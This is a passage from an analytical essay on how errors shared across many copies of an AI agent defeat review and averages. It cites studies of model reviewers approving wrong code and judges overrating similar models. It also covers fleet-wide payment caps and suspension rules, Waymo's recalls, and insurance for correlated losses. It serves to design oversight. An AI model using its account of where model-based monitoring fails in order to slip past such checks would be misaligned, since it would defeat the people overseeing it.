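The 5% miss rate in the calculation may be too low for this kind of reviewer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 projects, each with 20 requests that built on one another. All ten agents completed the same 16% of the projects, and none completed another 16%. If their results were independent, we would expect fewer than one project in the two groups combined. Some of this overlap must be due to differences in how difficult the projects were, as Jo and colleagues would point out.

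The same ten models then reviewed finished code. Seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong solutions. The other three were stricter but also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Reviewing code is harder than checking most refunds, so the figures don't transfer directly. They do suggest that a model's approval is weak evidence that work is free of mistakes another model has missed.

Shared errors could also make the track record look better than it should. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The bias was often larger for models from the same company. If the retailer had used a related model instead of a clerk to check its 4,600 refunds, that model might have reported no serious errors because it made the same ones as the agent.

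Checking against outside facts avoids much of this. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes estimating when a panel of models is likely to approve the same false claims, and checking those approvals against source documents. For refunds, the sources would be the courier's delivery record, the original order and the bank's list of earlier payments. A simple program that compares the refund with the amount the customer paid has faults of its own, but a persuasive complaint can't change its result. In Cuadron and Gupta's tests, telling the agents only that an outside check had failed, and letting them try once to fix the problem, raised the share of completed projects from 51% to 59%.

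The retailer can measure shared misses by planting 400 wrong proposals among real ones and recording which reviewers catch each one. If each of the two reviewers misses about 20, they should both miss about one proposal if their errors are independent, and about 12 if 60% of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause. The planted proposals need to resemble the agent's actual mistakes, because two models may both catch an obvious overpayment but both miss a forged receipt.

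## Limiting and suspending the combined authority of many copies

If one copy of the refund agent can pay up to $100 without review and handles 300 refunds a day, the retailer can lose at most $30,000 a day from that copy. A thousand copies with the same permission and workload could lose it $30 million a day. The chance of a loss that large depends on how often the copies fail together, which can't be determined from their average failure rate.

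### The same average with a different worst day

Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the retailer should expect about one error a day. More than a third of days will have none, and a day with ten or more will occur roughly once in 25,000 years.

Now suppose all the errors have one cause, such as a bank message that every copy misreads. Nothing goes wrong on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 copies fail on the other day. The average is still one error a day, but the retailer has a 31% chance of at least one such day in a year.

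Real copies probably fall somewhere in between. The table splits each copy's 0.1% risk into a part of its own and a part it shares with all the others:

| Share of the risk with a common cause | Average errors per day | Chance within a year of a day when all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 1 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 1 | 3.6% |
| 100% | 1 | 31% |

Kish's correction, applied to copies instead of refunds, gives the variance of the daily number of errors. The square root of that variance, the standard deviation, is about 1 error when the correlation between two copies' errors is 0, about 7 when it is 0.05, and about 32 when it is 1.

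Running more copies doesn't add days of observation, so a year without a collective failure is weak evidence that one won't happen. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of days with a collective failure is 3/365, or about one day every four months.

### Caps on all copies together

Since the retailer can't rule out a shared fault, it should limit what one could cost. The most it can lose is

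value the copies can pay per hour × hours until someone stops them

A limit of $100 per refund doesn't restrict the hourly total. If a fault made each copy pay out $100 every minute, 1,000 copies would pay out $6 million an hour. If ordinary refunds come to $350,000 an hour, a cap of $500,000 an hour across all copies would leave room for busy hours. If staff took three hours to stop the fault, it would then cost at most $1.5 million instead of $18 million.

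A program outside the copies has to enforce this cap, and each copy must reserve money before it pays. If the copies only looked up the remaining balance, all 1,000 could find the same $100 left and each spend it, exceeding the cap by almost $100,000. Customers will have to wait whenever a busy hour reaches the cap, and a fraudster could use it up deliberately. If the program breaks down, every copy has to stop paying. The retailer could avoid a shared counter by giving each copy $500 an hour, but then some copies would run out while others had money left.

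Some harmful actions cost the retailer nothing at the time. For example, the copies could wrongly tell 50,000 customers that their deadline for returns had passed. The retailer therefore also needs hourly caps on the number of payments, refusals and messages. These caps will cause queues on busy days, and someone will have to adjust them as the business grows.

Irreversible actions need the tightest cap. The retailer can cancel store credit, but it usually can't recall a bank transfer once the money has arrived. Holding transfers for a day gives a clerk time to check a sample. A clerk who checks 100 payments at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one wrong payment if a fault affects 5% of them, and a 63% chance if it affects 1%. However, every customer waits an extra day, including the great majority whose refunds were correct.

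Staggering the work helps when something new reaches all the copies at once, such as the first returns from a sale. If 50 copies start processing the returns and the other 950 wait two hours, a fault that staff notice within that time affects only 5% of the copies. The retailer must either accept slower service or keep spare capacity. Staggering by a few hours doesn't help with faults that take weeks to notice.

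The retailer could also run half the copies on another vendor's model. If each model has a shared fault on one day in 1,000, and the two models' faults are independent, all the copies fail together on one day in a million. But 500 of them fail on about one day in 500, which is half as many copies as with a single model, about twice as often. The retailer also has to build two track records and test two vendors' updates. The one-in-a-million figure is optimistic, given how strongly leading models' errors were correlated in the tests by Hossain and colleagues. It is probably better value to use the second model only for critical steps, such as releasing large payments, and to accept some delay when the models disagree.

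### One driver in thousands of cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has more public experience of this problem than any company that runs office agents. Its cars share a driving system called the Waymo Driver. When Waymo files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, it recalls this software and lists the defect as present in 100% of the vehicles covered. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can update or restrict all of them without asking customers to take them to a garage.

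Waymo also pools its cars' safety record. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes in total. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind reported to the police, although the rate in Austin was higher than for human drivers.

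The 271.3 million miles include many software releases. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller portions would weaken the statistics, and that it evaluates each new release separately before deployment. Combining the miles is a reasonable way to find out whether the cars have prevented injuries so far, but a poor way to spot one bad release. If a release drove 5% of the miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them.

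### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had worked with the earlier method of predicting what other road users would do. The release changed that method, and the software in some cars then classified them as blocking the bus.

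The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known error came on 22 September. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The cars received 12 citations and hit nobody, so even a complete count of crashes would not have revealed the fault.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. One case in January 2026 had a different cause, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. A software update to the cars can't correct that kind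 of mistake, and every car that requests help depends on the same remote service.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). This is encouraging, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

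### The freeway recalls and the California bar

Waymo has also had to suspend freeway driving more than once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the events of spring 2026, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the autumn counts:

| Dates in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, in six events | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures |
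| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, updated the software from 16 June and began to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Freeway service continued |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes | California barred driverless Waymo cars from its freeways on 11 November |

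Five of the Phoenix events happened on the same day, as did all seven near San Francisco. The fault was in every car, but it caused trouble only where cars met a particular arrangement of signs or cones. A shared fault can therefore stay hidden for months and then produce several errors in a few hours.

Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California also acted because of an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. California could not require this, but the cars in Phoenix had the same driving system as those in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations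 of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas. The cars could still drive on city streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one concerned police hand signals at intersections. That recall followed a collision that occurred after something briefly hid an officer directing a Waymo car. Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

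The recalls don't refute the finding of 82% fewer injury crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn closed-lane incidents, and the 82% figure excludes freeways. That exclusion also means the figure could not justify keeping the cars on freeways.

### Suspending one driver and suspending a fleet

When a court suspends a human driver's licence, it takes one person off the road without disrupting anyone else's travel. Other drivers with the same bad habit keep driving. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles also passed the school bus, and fining their drivers would not have corrected anyone else's driving.

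An error by one copy is evidence about every copy with the same software, so it makes little sense to suspend only the copies that made the error. On 18 May, seven of the 3,871 cars in the recall drove into the closed lanes near San Francisco. The other 3,864 did not, and suspending them would be unfair if they were human drivers, but they would probably have done much the same if they had met the same cones.

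The harm a suspension does depends on how much it covers. By Waymo's figures, there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles of city driving that human drivers took over from its cars. The actual increase may be smaller, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home instead, but a complete shutdown over a freeway fault could easily cause more injuries than it prevented. Waymo has published no such comparison for freeways, and the cars' failures there put construction workers at risk. It therefore made sense to bar the cars from freeways and leave them on city streets, at least on the evidence available in November.

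Waymo used an even narrower restriction after a single car drove into floodwater on 20 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep all 3,791 cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The cars could keep working elsewhere while Waymo developed a final fix, which was still unfinished in May.

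The same control over the whole fleet makes repair faster. Waymo corrected the school-bus behaviour in 3,067 cars in 12 days, faster than any authority could retrain that many human drivers. But the August update that brought out the fault had reached the cars in the same way. Repairs can also be incomplete. Cars drove into closed freeway lanes again little more than three months after Waymo began to resume service with the June update. A repaired version should therefore go through a staged release like any other new version, even when people are impatient to have the service back.

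### When to stop every copy

The retailer needs a rule for stopping all 1,000 refund copies, because somebody has to decide quickly and may be reluctant to stop them during the holiday season. If each copy has an independent 0.1% daily chance of a serious error, six or more errors should occur on the same day about once every four or five years. Stopping all the copies at the sixth error in a day would therefore cause few false alarms. Staff should act sooner if they can see that errors share a cause, such as when three wrongful payments follow the same bank message. The rule works only if someone finds the errors that day, which is another reason to keep checking a sample.

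The retailer should suspend the narrowest permission that covers the fault. If the copies misread gift-card orders, for example, the retailer can send refunds on those orders to a clerk and let the copies handle the rest. If nobody knows the cause, it should stop the copies from making any payments without review.

Stopping every copy is much harder than stopping one. One clerk can take over from one copy, but 1,000 copies handle 300,000 refunds a day, and the retailer won't have 1,000 spare clerks. It could prepare a simple program that pays only when the warehouse has scanned the returned item and the amount matches the order, and holds all other refunds. Some customers would then wait days for money they are owed. Without such a plan, managers will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running because they have no other way to process refunds.

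### How insurers treat losses that arrive together

The same arithmetic applies to an insurer that covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim caused by an AI agent. On average, the insurer pays $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it pays no more than $18 million in 99 years out of 100, so $20 million in annual premiums is almost always enough. If all the companies use one model and the claims all come from a fault in that model, the insurer pays nothing in most years, but about once in 100 years it pays $1 billion, which equals 50 years of premiums.

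Insurers usually handle such risks by excluding them, capping the payout for one event or passing part of them to other insurers. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million at one company, but not thousands of losses at once from one AI provider's mistake.

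Failures at ordinary software companies already cause shared losses of this kind. A November 2026 Claims Journal headline put insured losses from a Microsoft outage at $100 million to $700 million. A range that wide suggests that shared losses are hard to estimate even after they happen.

An insurer, too, needs more than a good average record. Waymo cites a study of 25 million miles, conducted with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, in which its cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. An insurer can use those figures to estimate the yearly cost of insuring one car. To insure the whole fleet, it also needs to know how many cars one bad software release could make crash before Waymo stopped them.

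The retailer should find out whether its insurance policy treats errors with a common cause as one event or as separate claims. Suppose a fault leads to 15,000 wrongful refunds of $100 each, for a total of $1.5 million, which is the most the hourly cap allows in three hours. If the policy treats them as one event and pays up to $1 million per event, the retailer bears the other $500,000. If it treats them as 15,000 separate claims and the retailer pays the first $1,000 of each, the retailer bears the whole loss.
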